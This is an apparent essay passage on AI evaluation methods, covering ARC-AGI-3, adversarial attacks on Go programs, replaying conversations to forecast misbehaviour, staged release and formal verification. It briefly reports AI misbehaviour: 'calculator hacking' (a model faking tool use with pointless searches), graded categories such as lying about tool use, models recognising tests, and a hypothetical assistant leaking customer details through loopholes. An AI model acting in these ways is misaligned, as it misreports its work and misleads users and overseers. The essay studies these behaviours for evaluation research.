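The individual games stayed new because ARC Prize keeps the test games unpublished, and Astra seems to have learned their rules as it played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve. Memorised answers cannot explain these results, which are good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules.

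The format's novelty did not last. Once a test is public, developers know what sort of task to prepare for, and they can prepare in many ways. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents tried short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Faisal mentions an ARC-AGI-2 model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small cannot have much general ability, so at least a third of those puzzles must be solvable with narrower skills.

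ARC Prize says that its games have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Someone choosing an AI system for an office would learn from the score that the system can work out the rules of a small closed world, but not whether it can cope with a client who changes their mind. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027, and the test will need replacing by that autumn if it lasts only as long as its predecessor.

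On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham suggests other ways to test generalisation, such as giving models a newly popular video game. Adamczewski doubts that the results would help much in predicting how the same model would do as a temporary office worker. Burnham responds by suggesting hidden tests in unrelated fields, to see whether scores rise together. He concedes that a company might still have bought training tasks that resemble one of the hidden tests. Akhtar and colleagues also found no clear sign that private test sets saturate more slowly than public ones.

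### Searching for the worst case

In an adversarial search, people or programs look for failures by trying inputs, seeing which ones bring the system closer to failing, and concentrating on those. This can find failures that a random sample of any practical size would miss.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts then learned the method and beat top Go programs without a computer's help. This weakness had not shown in KataGo's record against strong opponents. The earlier prediction that a leading chess program will beat a club player therefore holds for ordinary opponents, but it may not hold for someone who has studied the program's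 weaknesses.

The 97% measures how well the attack works. In ordinary games, KataGo's failure rate is close to zero because the positions the attack exploits hardly ever arise. Which figure matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack.

Developers often also want to use adversarial results to forecast how models will behave in actual use. OpenAI has long tested its models on "challenging prompts", real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether changes in those results matched changes in actual use. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts did little better than chance, getting the direction right 54% of the time.

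Selection probably explains some of this. Suppose a model replies badly one time in ten to each of 1,000 risky prompts. A tester who tries each prompt once will find about 100 failures. If the tester tries those 100 prompts again on the same model, it will fail only about ten and look much safer, although it has not changed. Retesting past failures can show whether a developer has fixed them, but not whether new ones have replaced them.

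Adversarial tests may still rank models usefully. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, has one AI system hold long, invented conversations with another to provoke serious misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared published Petri results for 11 models with a simple count of faulty replies to ordinary chat messages. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The paper suggests that ordinary chats may indicate how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Nothing published so far rules out the second explanation, which would make a good Petri score weaker evidence against rare, serious misconduct.

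A search that finds no failures shows only that those searchers found none with their method and budget. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, for example, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of defending Go programs. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, so a test that only repeated those attacks would have made those defences look successful. However, none of the three withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program.

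### Replaying real conversations

Evidence from use can show how often a system will fail in ordinary use, which new puzzles and attacks do not, and developers can collect some of this evidence before release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used the replay method described earlier, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with the previous model. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

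Replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in a comparison where challenging prompts did so 54% of the time. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 84% of the time. The models identified replayed conversations as possible tests about as rarely as real ones, which removes much of the problem with evaluation awareness for this kind of use.

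The predicted rates are less impressive. They correlated strongly with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so any forecast based on which ones were common would correlate well. A forecast of no change from the previous model is a harder baseline. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall.

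Replay gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 that did not. Williams and colleagues present this as a sign that replay helps when it matters. That is partly true, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and in those that did, a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is most clearly useful as a warning that something is about to get worse.

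The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model runs a pointless web search as if it were using a calculator. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from users asking new things. If the software had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

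This is encouraging for chat, where better engineering might close most of the gap. It is less so for agents, because a replay can repeat a user's message but can't easily recreate the files, web pages and accounts that an agent would have found at the time. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools, but their main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

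Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of about three. That is surprisingly good for data this old, and it means a regulator or university could make rough estimates without a company's private logs. Grading without the model's reasoning, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the others.

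In both studies, the same AI grader supplied the predictions and the "actual" rates, so if it misses some kind of deception in both, the forecast still looks accurate. More data wouldn't fix this. Sample size also limits what the studies can rule out. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 replies is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion uses.

### Learning after release

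Some failures will show up only in real use, and a staged release limits the harm they do. If a full release would lead to 1,000 harmful acts on the first day, giving the system to 1% of users first would lead to about ten, which may be enough for the developer to notice the problem and stop the release.

Ten people would still be harmed. That may be an acceptable way to learn about mistakes in a chat, but not about a leak of every customer's records, where one case is already too many. Staging also relies on somebody noticing the failure, and users who would report a crash may not spot a false answer that sounds confident. And a small release won't reveal a failure that appears only at full scale, such as an attack that becomes worth the effort once millions of people depend on the system.

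Driverless cars provide the best evidence from use. Waymo's figures for its 271 million driverless miles work out to about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. This is far stronger evidence than any driving test could give, because the cars drove on real roads among real drivers. But it became available only after the cars had been in crashes. And because Waymo chose where to drive, the record is good evidence about the next million miles in the same cities but weaker evidence about driving in a new city.

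Use also keeps changing, sometimes in response to the system. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions account for some of that variation, and these updates are part of real use. A measured rate therefore goes out of date, so a developer has to keep sampling while the system is in service. Incident reports can't supply the rate, but they are good for discovering kinds of failure nobody had thought of.

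### Tests whose items are the goal

If every test is a proxy for something else, one remedy is to test that thing directly. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from Epoch AI, consists of unsolved mathematics problems that at least one mathematician would like to see solved. Each contributor also writes a program that checks proposed solutions. Burnham favours this kind of benchmark because each success is valuable in itself.

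Such items also resist contamination, because a model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist, although someone may have published one in a paper that everyone overlooked. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That proof is itself real mathematics, so there is no gap between the test and the work it is meant to represent.

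Tests built on unsolved problems leave out most of what people want to know, because a program can check few kinds of work. Burnham says the hard part is finding unsolved problems that are both interesting and checkable by a program, and that AI systems have not been good at suggesting them. Outside mathematics, tests of the "real thing" would need human judges, and he proposes using competitions and reviews that already have them. Google did this when it submitted its system's solutions to the International Mathematical Olympiad anonymously, to be marked like any student's. A model could likewise enter a short-story competition or send a paper through peer review. Results would come slowly and cost more, but a good result would show that the model can do the work being judged.

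A solved problem also can't be reused as a test, and its solution doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A model that proves one theorem in a hundred attempts is valuable to mathematics, but the same success rate would be disastrous in a pharmacy. Conduct has hardly any equivalent to such a problem, because proving a conjecture has an end point, whereas a system has to keep behaving well in whatever situation comes next.

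### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can show that a property holds in every situation. In formal verification, researchers treat a program as a mathematical object, state a property of it precisely, and derive that property by logical steps that a computer can check. This works even for a division circuit with too many inputs to test, because a proof does not go through them one by one.

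Labour used to be the obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a much faster way. In a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Relying on these proofs requires little trust in Claude, because a separate program checks each step and rejects a bad proof.

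Such a proof gives an exact guarantee, and therefore a narrow one. For example, one result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or wrong answers that don't involve a memory error. Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers often use them to break into computer systems, but a user who heard only that the library was "proved safe" would expect far more.

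Extending such proofs to an AI system that "behaves well" is difficult because someone must first state precisely what that means. For example, a programmer could try to stop a bank's assistant from revealing one customer's details to another by specifying that no reply may contain another customer's account number. The assistant could satisfy that rule and still disclose details by spelling the digits out as words, or by mentioning that the customer's neighbour has just missed a mortgage payment. Each loophole can be closed once someone has thought of it, but nobody has a complete definition of a disclosure, let alone of good behaviour. Researchers can prove that some image classifiers keep the same answer when each pixel changes by a tiny amount, but that property is easy to write down, unlike the ability to recognise a cow wherever it stands.

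The property being proved also has to connect the system's output with its effects. Whether a dose of medicine is safe depends on the patient, so proving that an assistant never recommends a harmful dose would require a mathematical description of patients. Unlike a memory error, harm to a patient happens outside the computer, whose workings engineers can describe almost completely.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides an autonomous system's goals into those it must never violate, such as avoiding collisions, and those it must eventually reach, such as arriving at its destination. Proofs work best for the first kind, but a car that never leaves the garage meets all of those goals. Sifakis argues that even from an accurate model of the world, a system can learn only what might happen, not what it should do when goals conflict. He adds that judging a system by its behaviour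 is not enough, because trust also depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions.

### The case for trying anyway

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) acknowledge these problems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and think researchers should work on them. They propose building safety cases from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a bound on the chance of harm.

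They argue that testing is not enough when a single failure would be catastrophic, because there is no acceptable number of failures to learn from. Engineers in fields such as aviation already have to give positive reasons to believe that a design is safe. The world model can be inexact, as long as the range of effects it allows includes the true one. The verifier can check each plan or program that a neural network produces and block those that fail, so nobody has to prove things about the whole network. Finally, they expect AI to do much of the work. This was mostly a hope in 2024, but the 123 libraries make it much more believable, at least for proofs about software.

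The main reason for doubt is that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world. By simple probability,

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in 100 million, but experts think there is a one in 100 chance that the model leaves out something important. The bound on the total is then about 1%, and a better proof would not improve it. The only way to become more confident in the model is to compare it with the world, which involves the same difficulties as testing, including sampling and unfamiliar cases. Allowing for a wider range of effects makes the model more likely to be right, but the verifier will then block more harmless plans. Pérez-Acle's cautious gatekeeper had this problem even with very simple programs.

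Sifakis is sceptical that AI components alone can meet the standard for safety-critical systems, which he puts at about one failure in 100 million hours. Testing could hardly show that a system meets it, as that would take about 300 million hours without a failure. But the standard is much stricter than what people accept on the roads, where the American death rate given earlier comes to about 27 deaths in 100 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's cars went into service without a proof that they drive safely, and their record so far suggests that waiting for one would have left more people dead or at least injured. That reasoning works because car crashes are frequent, limited in scale and easy to count, so it doesn't apply to a kind of failure that could happen only once.

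In the near term, proofs may be most useful for the software around an AI system. The bank doesn't have to define every possible disclosure if the assistant can never read a second customer's records. The login system is ordinary code, so engineers can prove whether it opens only one account per conversation, whatever a customer or attacker types. The assistant could still give that customer bad advice, and the bank would have to look at its conversations to find out how often it does.
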